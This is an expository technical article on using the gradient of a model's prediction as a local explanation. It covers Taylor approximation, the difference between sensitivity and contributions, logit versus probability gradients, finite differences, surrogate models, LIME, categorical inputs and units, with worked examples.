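# The gradient of a prediction as a local explanation: sensitivity analysis with few inputs and with many

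## What the gradient says about one prediction

In machine learning, sensitivity analysis explains a single prediction of a trained model by measuring how the output would respond if each input changed slightly. The result is a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each input. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that gradient methods have a long history in the field. They also take little computation, since one backward pass through a neural network yields the whole list. But people tend to want a broader explanation than a gradient provides. Somebody who asks why a model turned down a loan application may want to know what would have changed the decision, or what the decision was based on. The gradient is directly relevant to the first question, but by itself it can be badly misleading about the second, even for a model simple enough to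 write on one line.

### Slopes of the prediction function

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) ignores the inner workings of a trained model and treats it as a prediction function $f$. The function takes a list of $d$ numbers, the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number. The output may be a physical quantity such as the strength of a block of concrete, the probability of a class, or the raw score (the logit) from which a classifier computes that probability. A classifier with many classes has one such function for each class.

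To get a partial derivative, hold every feature fixed except one, nudge that one by a small amount $h$, and divide the change in the output by $h$. The partial derivative is the value that this ratio approaches as $h$ shrinks to nothing:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + h, \dots, x_d) - f(x_1, \dots, x_d)}{h}$$

The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives at one input. Suppose a model has learned to compute the area of a rectangle, $f = ab$, and the input has width $a = 3$ and height $b = 4$. Widening the rectangle adds area at a rate equal to its height, so the partial derivative for $a$ is 4. Similarly, the partial derivative for $b$ equals the width, 3. The gradient at this input is therefore (4, 3), and it would change if the rectangle had different dimensions.

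With the gradient in hand, one can predict the output at nearby inputs without running the model again. Multiply each slope by the step taken in that feature and add up the results:

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \Delta_i$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. It replaces the model near one input with a linear model whose coefficients are the partial derivatives at that input. If both sides of the rectangle grow by 0.1, the formula gives 12 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 12.7, and the true area is 12.71. If both sides grow by 2, the formula gives 26, and the true area is 30. The error in each case is the product of the two steps, which a sum of separate effects cannot represent. The approximation is therefore accurate near the input and gets worse with distance, at a rate that depends on how curved $f$ is around that input.

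In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) call the gradient of a class probability the explanation vector and describe how to read its entries. A positive entry means the output would rise if that feature increased slightly from its current value, and a negative entry means it would fall. The entry's absolute value gives the strength of the response, in units of output per unit of the feature.

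The list as a whole also has a meaning. Of all the small steps of a given length that one could take from $x$, the step in the direction of the gradient raises the output most. This follows from the Taylor formula: the predicted change is the sum of products of slopes and steps, and for a fixed length of step that sum is largest when the steps are in proportion to the slopes. From the 3-by-4 rectangle, a step of length 0.1 spent entirely on width adds 0.4 to the area. Spent entirely on height it adds 0.3. Split in the ratio 4 to 3, as 0.08 and 0.06, it adds about 0.5. Reversing every sign gives the direction of steepest decrease, which Baehrens and colleagues recommend looking at when the model has put a case in the positive class and one wants to know what would move it out. (The "length" of a step that mixes centimetres with years is a slippery notion, and the direction of steepest increase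 changes with the choice of units.)

### Local and global explanation

A gradient is a local explanation because it describes how the model behaves at and near one particular input. It can differ sharply from a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves over all inputs.

Baehrens and colleagues give an example with two features, in which one class fills a triangle in the plane and the other class surrounds it. A standard feature-selection method would correctly rate the two features as equally important over the whole training set. Beside two of the triangle's edges, though, the classification depends almost completely on a single feature, a different one for each edge, while along the hypotenuse and at the corners both contribute. Which feature matters therefore depends on where the case lies. A feature's mean slope can hide this altogether, because it is zero if the feature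 raises the output for half the cases and lowers it by as much for the rest.

Other global methods look for the input that produces the highest output for a class, a kind of prototype. Samek and colleagues point out that these prototypes can help validate a model but are of little use for understanding a particular case near the decision boundary.

The gradient is computed from the prediction function alone, so it does not depend on whether the prediction was correct. Baehrens and colleagues consider this a strength because they can use their framework to explain a classifier's decisions even when its error rate is high. It also means that a sensible-looking gradient is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

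### What would change the output, and what produced it

The function $f = 2a + 5b$ outputs 20 at the point $a = 10$, $b = 0$. Its gradient is (2, 5), which ranks $b$ first because one more unit of $b$ would add 5 to the output, while one more unit of $a$ would add only 2. But compared with an input in which both features are zero, the entire 20 comes from $a$, since 2 × 10 = 20 and 5 × 0 = 0.

Both rankings are correct. Someone who wants to raise the output should change $b$, while someone checking the evidence behind this output of 20 should look at $a$. The function is linear with two inputs, and its gradient is exact everywhere, so calculating the gradient more accurately would not make the two rankings agree.

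*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars in pictures. Sensitivity analysis shows which changes to the pixels would raise or lower the network's score for "car". It does not answer the more basic question of which parts of the picture produced the present score. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) also lists this as a limitation of the method, which explains the function's variation but not its value.

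An answer to the more basic question takes the form of contributions, shares of the output that one credits to the separate features. The simplest recipe multiplies each slope by the distance between the feature's value and some reference value $\tilde{x}_i$, the baseline:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Samek and colleagues note that a feature gets a large $R_i$ only if its value differs from the baseline and the model is sensitive to it. The gradient measures only sensitivity, which is why $b$ ranks first by gradient but gets zero here.

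The contributions depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the sensible comparison for $f = 2a + 5b$ is a typical case with $a = 8$ and $b = 4$, where the output is 36. Then $a$ contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and $b$ contributes 5 × (−4) = −20, which together account for the drop from 36 to 20. The gradient is the same as before, but $b$, which contributed nothing in the earlier comparison, is now the main reason for the output because its absence is unusual relative to the new baseline.

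Some such choice is unavoidable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, observe that a contribution method has to find $d$ unknown scores from one prediction, a problem with infinitely many solutions, so researchers impose requirements to narrow the options. One widely accepted requirement is completeness: the scores should add up to the output, or to its difference from the baseline output. The plain gradient fails this requirement, since its scores add up to 2 + 5 = 7, not 20. But it needs no baseline and has exactly one value wherever $f$ is smooth, so a person computing it has fewer decisions to defend.

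For curved functions, the recipe must also specify where to measure the slope. Samek and colleagues measure it at the baseline. For the baseline they choose a nearby "root point", an input at which $f$ is zero, so that the contributions add up approximately to the whole output. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* splits the full Taylor expansion around such a point into three parts: the output at the reference point, a linear part with a separate term for each feature, and a remainder that contains the curvature and the interactions between features. The recipe keeps the linear part and drops the remainder.

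The size of the remainder depends on the case. For the 3-by-4 rectangle and a baseline of zero width and zero height, both slopes are zero at the baseline, so both contributions are zero and the remainder is the entire area of 12. Measuring the slopes at the input instead gives 4 × 3 = 12 for width and 3 × 4 = 12 for height, which add up to twice the area. (Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input, gives 6 and 6.) The gradient still correctly describes the effect of small changes, but turning slopes into contributions takes an additional assumption, which is close to harmless when $f$ is nearly linear between the baseline and the input.

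Many practitioners square the partial derivatives and use the squares as scores. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) shows that these squares, though they measure sensitivity, are also contributions relative to an unusual baseline, a point an infinitesimal step from the input in the direction of steepest descent. For $f = 2a + 5b$ at (10, 0), that baseline is $(10 - 2\delta, -5\delta)$ for an infinitesimal $\delta$, and the output there is $20 - 29\delta$. The feature $a$ accounts for $4\delta$ of the $29\delta$ difference, and $b$ for $25\delta$. Squared gradients therefore fully decompose the difference in output between this case and a nearly identical one, but people seldom want that difference explained.

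### Concrete, and a simulation with known effects

Samek and colleagues apply the contribution form to a real prediction. The Concrete Compressive Strength dataset records the ingredients and age of concrete samples and the pressure they withstood. For one sample, a simple two-layer neural network predicted low strength. According to the contributions, the prediction was low because of a low concentration of cement and a below-average age, which a high quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset.

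Cement's contribution is negative. It equals the slope multiplied by the difference between the amount of cement and its reference value. If the amount is below the reference value, the slope must therefore be positive, meaning that more cement raises the predicted strength. Cement then has a positive sign in the gradient at the reference point and a negative sign in the list of contributions for the same prediction. An engineer who mistook the contributions for the gradient would conclude that adding cement weakens concrete. The engineer would catch that mistake by common sense, but might miss the same mistake with a less familiar ingredient, such as a superplasticizer.

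The example also shows why both lists can be useful. Samek and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a low predicted strength could help someone find small adjustments to the mixture that would raise it. The slopes at the present mixture are the relevant numbers for this. Slag has already raised this sample's predicted strength a good deal, but its contribution alone does not show whether adding more slag would raise it further than adding cement.

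A cleaner test needs data whose true effects are known. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated theirs from the formula

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with means 0 and 2 respectively, $X_3$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, $X_4$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They trained a neural network on 2,000 cases and computed explanations for 1,000 test cases.

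The plain gradient was close to one for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$, whatever the feature's value. $X_2$ therefore gets nearly the same score when it is 4 as when it is 0, although it adds 4 to the outcome in the first case and nothing in the second. For $X_3$ the gradients were spread almost evenly, as expected, since the slope of $X_3^2$ is $2X_3$. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, reduced the scatter but did not change the pattern.

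Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which amounts to the contribution recipe with a baseline of zero. Its scores had distributions that followed the effects in the formula. For $X_3$, only the shape can match, because with a perfect fit slope times value is $2X_3^2$, double the true effect, as it was for the rectangle. When Koenen and Wright used Integrated Gradients and moved the baseline from zero to each feature's average, the scores for $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ shifted downwards. The average contribution of $X_2$, for example, is about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with its mean as the baseline.

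Koenen and Wright conclude that plain gradients are unsuitable for attributing individual effects, and they are surely right about contributions. But the gradient very nearly recovered the true slopes in the formula, which are 1, 1, $2X_3$ and 1. The same results therefore also show that it can estimate slopes well in an easy setting, with four inputs, no interactions and plenty of data.

Koenen and Wright address a broader problem, which other researchers have named the disagreement problem. Popular explanation methods, applied to the same prediction, often pick out different features as important. Koenen and Wright reproduced this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. They argue that the methods disagree mainly because they measure different things, and much less because some are worse than others. The two rankings of $a$ and $b$ above also differ because they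 measure different things, so neither is a mistake.

### From pruning networks to explaining single cases

Researchers computed these derivatives for small neural networks, mostly for other purposes, well before anyone used them to explain predictions about images. *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Zurada, 1994), a grant progress report, includes a paper by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete on finding inputs that could be removed from a network. They worked out the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and noticed that the values differ between training examples even though the weights stay the same, because the neurons operate at different points on their response curves.

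Local explanation rests on that observation. It was a problem for pruning, so the three authors pooled the values over the training set. They considered a root-mean-square average, an average of absolute values (so that positive and negative slopes would not cancel) and a maximum, which protects an input that matters in only a few cases. In their first experiment, the network had four inputs, one of them irrelevant, and they identified it from the pooled sensitivities. A network without that input trained to the same accuracy. When they deleted a useful input instead, the error stayed near 0.25, against a target of 0.001. The ranking was less accurate in a second experiment with 20 inputs, where two inputs with a real but weak influence ranked below some that had none.

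In *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995) added up the length of the gradient over the data to get one number for a whole network, rather than a score for each feature. They reasoned that a network whose output changes too much when its inputs change slightly has fitted noise. They trained networks from 50 random starting points on each of four curve-fitting tasks and compared this number with the error on held-out data. The correlation ranged from 0.089 to 0.874, so the number predicted error well on some tasks and barely at all on at least one. An index that also included second derivatives did better, with correlations from 0.664 to 0.958.

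Baehrens and colleagues used the derivative to describe a single case again. They objected that existing methods took an "ensemble view", assessing the features once for the whole dataset. The claim in their abstract that only decision trees could explain individual predictions at the time goes rather far. Their own survey of related work cites two 2008 papers, by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, that explained individual predictions by measuring how the output changed when features were left out. The gradient describes the effect of moving a data point rather than deleting part of it, and the movement can be in any direction, with several features changing at once. The model stays fixed, unlike in the older statistical practice of removing a data point from the training set to see how the fitted model changes.

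Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended gradient explanations to images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. For a given photograph, they computed the derivative of the raw class score with respect to every pixel, took absolute values (the largest of the three where a pixel had red, green and blue channels), and displayed the result as a picture called a saliency map. They cited Baehrens and colleagues for a similar, earlier technique, but some later writers, such as Koenen and Wright, credit Simonyan and colleagues with introducing the gradient method.

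Simonyan and colleagues motivated the map with a linear model, in which, they wrote, the magnitude of a pixel's weight defines its importance. The example $f = 2a + 5b$ calls this step into question, because a weight determines how much the score would change with the pixel, not how much of the present score the pixel supplied. They also gave the accurate reading, that a large derivative marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to coincide with the location of the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on examples with the objects' positions marked. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, and it suggests that the pixels with the largest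 derivatives do tend to fall on the object. The result also depended partly on a separate colour-segmentation step, which they added because they expected the maps to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

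## Computing the gradient and putting it in comparable units

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a raw class score, whereas Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability. For the same model and input, these two gradients can differ in size by a factor of a hundred, and with three or more classes they can differ in sign. So the first choice is which output to differentiate. The next choices are the method of differentiation, how to treat models with no useful derivative, the units, and whether to keep the signs.

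### Logit or probability

A classifier with two classes usually computes a logit $z$ and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The derivative of this function is $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

Within one prediction, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradients of the logit and the probability have the same signs and rank the features in the same order. Comparisons between predictions go wrong because the factor changes with $p$. For example, a feature might raise the logit by 0.5 per unit. At a logit of 0, the probability is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25, so the feature raises the probability by 0.125 per unit. At a logit of 6, the probability is 0.9975 and the factor is about 0.0025, so the same feature raises the probability by only 0.0012 per unit.

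The second number is correct, but it is small because the probability, 0.9975, is already close to 1. The feature has the same weight in the model as before. The number is also a poor guide to large changes. Lowering the feature by 12 units would bring the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.5, a drop of almost 0.5, whereas extrapolating from the gradient gives a drop of 0.015.

With more than two classes, a network computes one logit $z_k$ per class and converts them with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Since the gradient of $p_c$ is $p_c$ times the gradient of its logarithm,

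$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \Big)$$

A feature thus raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average across classes. Suppose classes A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a feature raises their logits by 1, 3 and 0 per unit. The average slope is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.7. A's logit rises with the feature, but A's probability changes by 0.5 × (1 − 1.7) = −0.35 per unit because B's logit rises faster. An explanation of A's logit would therefore give the feature the opposite sign from an explanation of A's probability.

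*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap of an image from gradients inside the network. The heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. A logit heatmap may highlight a region that supports another class, and the subtraction removes that region.

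Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a more basic objection to logit gradients in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function $g(x)$ to all of them changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves every probability the same. In the example, adding $5x$ changes the slopes to 6, 8 and 5 and the average to 6.7, so A's slope is still 0.7 below the average. Choosing $g = -z_A$ makes A's logit, and therefore its gradient, zero for every input without changing the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

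Their objection does not apply to the two-class model with one logit, where $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the probability determines the logit. With many classes, the same quantity is the log-odds of one class against all the others combined. Its gradient is $\nabla p_c$ divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$, which in the example is −0.35 / 0.25 = −1.4. Adding the same function to every logit does not change this gradient, and it does not shrink merely because the model is confident, so it seems a good choice for comparing cases. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests using the logarithm of the probability instead. Its gradient is also unaffected by the added function, but it goes to zero as the class's probability approaches 1.

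Logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits of a softmax classifier also define an implicit model of how typical an input is of each class, and ordinary training may happen to bring this model close to the real data. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implicit models matched the data more or less closely. Gradients from networks with a closer match were better at finding pixels that one could replace without hurting accuracy. They even found such pixels for the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This supports their view that logit gradients carry information about the implicit model of the data, and they advise practitioners to avoid using logit gradients. They also show that gradients of probabilities are not completely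 safe, because a very fine ripple added to the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) hardly changes its value but can change its slope enormously.

Researchers have not settled on either output. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores* generally favours probabilities, with an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods' performance varied between the two outputs, but that logits gave better localisation, meaning the highlighted pixels were more often in the right place. Even with better localisation, the slope of a logit does not answer a question about probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit by convention and ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores.

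Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector on probabilities throughout, but their definitions do not all have the same sign. For two classes, with $p(x)$ the probability of the positive class, the explanation vector at an input $x_0$ is

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x=x_0}$$

For any number of classes they start from the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities and picks the most likely class, $g^*(x_0)$. The explanation vector is then the gradient of the probability that the class is *not* the predicted one:

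$$\zeta(x_0) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x} P\big(Y \neq g^*(x_0) \mid X = x\big)\,\Big|_{x=x_0}$$

A positive entry in $\zeta$ therefore means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. The two definitions agree when the model predicts the negative class, but every feature's sign is reversed when it predicts the positive class, because then $\zeta = -\eta$.

### Ways to compute the derivative

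For a neural network, backpropagation gives the exact derivative. Training uses it to get derivatives with respect to the weights, and for an explanation the backward pass continues down to the inputs. For example, a network might have two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2)$, and the output $f = 3h_1 - 2h_2$. At the input (2, 0.5) both units are active, and the output has slope 3 with respect to $h_1$ and −2 with respect to $h_2$. Backpropagation multiplies each slope by the weight that connects the unit to an input and adds the results, which gives 3 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 1 for $x_1$ and 3 × 1 + (−2) × (−2) = 7 for $x_2$. At the input (1, 2) the second unit receives −3 and outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, which is (3, 3).

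Baehrens and colleagues work out a closed formula for Gaussian process classifiers, which they used to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Such a classifier compares a new case with every training case through a similarity function $k$, called the kernel. It computes a score $\bar f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$ with a learned weight $\alpha_i$ for each training case, and also a variance $v(x)$ that measures its uncertainty about the score. The probability is $p = \Phi\big(\bar f / \sqrt{1+v}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varphi$ for the bell-shaped normal density, the gradient is

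$$\nabla p = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\bar f}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)\left[\frac{\nabla \bar f}{\sqrt{1+v}} - \frac{\bar f}{2(1+v)^{3/2}}\,\nabla v\right]$$

The factor in front has the same role as $p(1-p)$ in the logistic case. It is largest at a probability of 0.5 and shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The first term in the brackets is the slope of the score, reduced where the model is uncertain. The second term accounts for the change in uncertainty. If the score is positive and the variance grows in some direction, this term pulls the probability towards 0.5 for a step in that direction.

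This second term can reverse the sign of the gradient. Suppose the score is 1.2 and the variance is 0.44, which gives a probability of 0.84, and a feature raises the score by 0.1 per unit and the variance by 0.3. The first term is 0.083 and the second is 0.104. The density, 0.242, multiplies the first term minus the second, so the probability falls by 0.005 per unit although the score rises.

Both slopes inside the brackets come from the kernel. Baehrens and colleagues use $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-w\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2)$, for which

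$$\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial x_j} = -2w \sum_i \alpha_i \exp(-w\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2)\,(x_j - x_{ij})$$

A step towards a training case with a positive weight raises the score, a step towards one with a negative weight lowers it, and distant cases hardly count. The slope of the variance is

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial k(x,x)}{\partial x_j} - 2\,k_*^{\top}(K+S)^{-1}\frac{\partial k_*}{\partial x_j}$$

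Here $k_*$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training cases, and $K$ holds the similarities of the training cases to one another. $S$ is a diagonal matrix of variances, one per training case. These variances come from expectation propagation, an approximation needed because the exact calculation is intractable. The first term is zero for this kernel, since the similarity of a case to itself is always 1.

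Sometimes a model is available only as a service that returns predictions. One can then estimate each partial derivative by a finite difference, for which the central version is usually best:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(\dots, x_i + h, \dots) - f(\dots, x_i - h, \dots)}{2h}$$

For $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with $h = 0.1$, the one-sided ratio from the definition of the derivative gives 6.1, while the central difference gives exactly 6. The central difference needs two model runs per feature, which means 20 runs for ten features and about 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If $h$ is very small, rounding can hide the change in the output. Single-precision numbers near 0.9 are about 0.00000006 apart, so with a slope of 0.01 and a step of a millionth, an output near 0.9 changes by too little to register. If the model is smooth, trying several step sizes and looking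 for a range where the answer is stable avoids steps that are too large or too small.

### Models with no usable derivative

A decision tree is not smooth. Suppose a tree gives a loan applicant a probability of 0.2 if income is below 30,000 euros and 0.6 otherwise. For someone who earns 29,500 euros the derivative is exactly zero, although another 500 euros would triple the probability. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes that derivatives are unsuitable for tree-based models such as random forests. An alternative is to pick a step and report the resulting change in the prediction, without dividing by the step. *fmeffects* (2023), which describes a software package of that name, calls this a forward marginal effect:

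$$\text{FME} = f(x_S + h_S,\, x_{-S}) - f(x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of features to change, $h_S$ holds the chosen steps, and $x_{-S}$ holds the features that stay fixed. For the applicant above, the effect of a 1,000-euro step is 0.4 and the effect of a 100-euro step is zero. Both values are exact for the tree and clearly not slopes, but they don't give the effect of any other step.

Baehrens and colleagues wanted explanation vectors for classifiers that return only a label, such as nearest neighbours, and for support vector machines, whose raw score fades to zero far from the data and can therefore slope the wrong way there. Their solution is to build a smooth imitation of the classifier and differentiate that. Logistic regression or a Gaussian process could serve as the imitation, but they chose Parzen windows:

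1. Collect a set of points $x_i$ and label each one with the class that the original classifier predicts for it. The true labels play no part. The training inputs will do, and since the classifier can label any input, one can generate as many more as needed.
2. Put a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on every point, with height proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ at $x$.
3. Estimate the probability of a class at $x$ as its share of the total bump height there.
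4. Choose $\sigma$ by counting how often the imitation and the original predict different classes on a set of test points, and take the width with the fewest disagreements.
5. Differentiate the estimated probability of all classes except the one that the original classifier predicted.

Their formula for the last step looks forbidding, but it simplifies to

$$\hat\zeta(x_0) = \frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma^2}\,\big(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{own}}\big)$$

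where $q$ is the estimated probability of the other classes. The two $m$'s are weighted averages of the points in the other classes and of the points in the predicted class, with the bump heights at $x_0$ as weights. The explanation vector therefore points from the nearby cases of the case's own class towards the nearby cases of the others.

The width $\sigma$ strongly affects the explanation, and counting disagreements does not always determine which width to use. For example, with a single feature, one point of the predicted class at 0 and one point of the other class at 2, the explanation for a case at 0.5 is 0.39 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.0000036 when $\sigma = 0.25$. Both imitations switch class at exactly 1, so they agree on every label even though their gradients at 0.5 differ by a factor of about 100,000.

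Baehrens and colleagues had this problem when they imitated a support vector machine. The width at which the imitation best matched the machine's labels gave useful vectors only along the class boundaries and zero vectors elsewhere. A larger width gave vectors in the interior that pointed to the other class, and the researchers considered it more useful in practice. An even larger width left the vectors pointing in only two directions, and some were wrong. The researchers also warn that fitting the imitation takes care when there are many features, although on images of handwritten digits theirs disagreed with the original on only 2% of test cases. Because the imitation learns only from labels, two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, even if their scores differ.

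### LIME's local fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also replaces the model with a simpler one, but only around a single case. It generates inputs near the case, runs the model on them, fits a linear model to the predictions, and reports the coefficients. Whether these coefficients approximate the gradient, as one would expect, depends on a detail of the implementation.

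Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version that keeps numerical features as they are and draws the nearby inputs $a$ from a normal distribution around the case, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. They prove that, with enough samples, the coefficient of feature $i$ approaches

$$\frac{\text{cov}\big(f(a),\, a_i\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right]$$

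The right-hand side is the average gradient over the neighbourhood, which is what SmoothGrad computes. The left-hand side needs only predictions, so it also works for a tree. If only income varies, the slope per thousand euros for the applicant with 29,500 euros is practically zero with noise of 100 euros, 0.14 with noise of 1,000 euros and 0.016 with noise of 10,000 euros. As with Parzen windows, whether the model has a slope, and how steep it is, depends on the scale the analyst chooses.

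When gradients are available, averaging them directly, as SmoothGrad does, takes less computation than LIME. Agarwal and colleagues' bounds on the number of samples needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features itself for LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds, and SmoothGrad still needed fewer than LIME.

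By default, however, LIME first cuts each numerical feature into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyse this procedure for tabular data, with bin edges at the quartiles of the training set. For each new input, LIME picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. It then replaces the value with 1 if it falls in the same bin as the case being explained and with 0 otherwise. Finally, it fits a linear model to these ones and zeros, giving more weight to inputs close to the case. Each coefficient therefore describes the effect of a feature being in the same bin as the case rather than in another bin. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the user learns that it matters for a feature to lie between, for example, 1.5 and 7.8.

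Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, each coefficient in the explanation is proportional to the corresponding partial derivative. They welcome this result because features that the model ignores get a coefficient near zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. When they explain $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that have no effect, they get coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equal in size. When they reduce the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappears from the explanation.

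Their formula also implies that the constant can be negative. If a case lies in the lowest quartile of a feature that raises the output, being in that quartile lowers the prediction compared with being elsewhere, so the coefficient is negative although the slope is positive. Someone who reads the coefficient as a gradient would advise changing the feature in the wrong direction.

LIME for text and images also departs from the plain gradient. For a linear text model, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds coefficients of about 1.36 times the model's weight times the feature's value, which is close to gradient times input. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth image models, the coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over patches of the image. So depending on the variant, LIME's output is either an average slope or closer to a contribution.

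### Categorical inputs

A categorical feature such as marital status can't change by a small amount. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) treat the gradient as undefined for categorical features of medical records and score those features only by their network's attention weights.

Software may still return a slope for a categorical input. A category is often encoded as a column that contains 1 if the case belongs to it and 0 if not, and a network can compute an output for 0.01 in that column too. The slope is then a correct derivative of the function, but it describes a change to values that no case can have. Suppose the logit is −2 when the column is 0, and membership of the category adds 4. The slope of the probability is 0.105 × 4 = 0.42, but switching the column from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, a change of 0.76.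 If each category has its own column, switching one on also means switching another off, and a single partial derivative leaves out the effect of that second change.

Switching the category and running the model again is simpler and more accurate. *fmeffects* defines the effect of a categorical feature this way, as the change in the prediction when the feature is set to a chosen reference category. In an example with weather data, the software changes each dry day to a rainy one. The average leaves out days that already had rain, because their effect would be zero. Counts have a milder version of the same problem, because they can't change by less than 1.

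### Units

A partial derivative is the change in output per unit change in a feature, so its size depends on the feature's unit. For example, a score might rise by 0.01 per year of age and by 0.000002 per euro of income.

| Unit of age, unit of income | Effect of age | Effect of income | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, euro | 0.01 | 0.000002 | Age |
| Month, thousand euros | 0.00083 | 0.002 | Income |
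| Standard deviation (15 years, 20,000 euros) | 0.15 | 0.04 | Age |

The model is the same in every row. Measuring a feature in units $s$ times as large multiplies its slope by $s$, so a choice of units can put any feature with a nonzero slope at the top of the list.

The usual remedy is to standardise the slopes, multiplying each by the standard deviation of its feature. The result no longer depends on the arbitrary choice of units, so age gets 0.15 whether the data record it in months or years. The direction of steepest increase also becomes much more sensible, pairing 2.25 years of age with 800 euros of income, instead of the 0.00045 euros it gives when computed in years and euros.

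But one standard deviation may not be a fair unit for comparison, because its size depends on the population. Among applicants whose incomes have a standard deviation of 100,000 euros, the standardised effect of income would be 0.2 and income would rank first, for the same person and the same model. A standard deviation may also be far too large a step for the gradient to be a reliable guide. The figure of 0.15, for example, assumes that the slope at the applicant's present age would hold for 15 years. Standard deviations also don't measure how hard an input is to change. An applicant can perhaps earn another 1,000 euros but can only wait to become older. If the purpose is to advise someone, steps that the person could take are better units.

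One practical mistake is to standardise twice. Baehrens and colleagues and Lotfian Delouee and colleagues both normalise the inputs with the mean and spread of the training set before passing them to the model, so the gradient is already per standard deviation. Dividing 0.15 by 15 recovers the effect per year. Multiplying by 15 would standardise a second time and give 2.25, a meaningless number.

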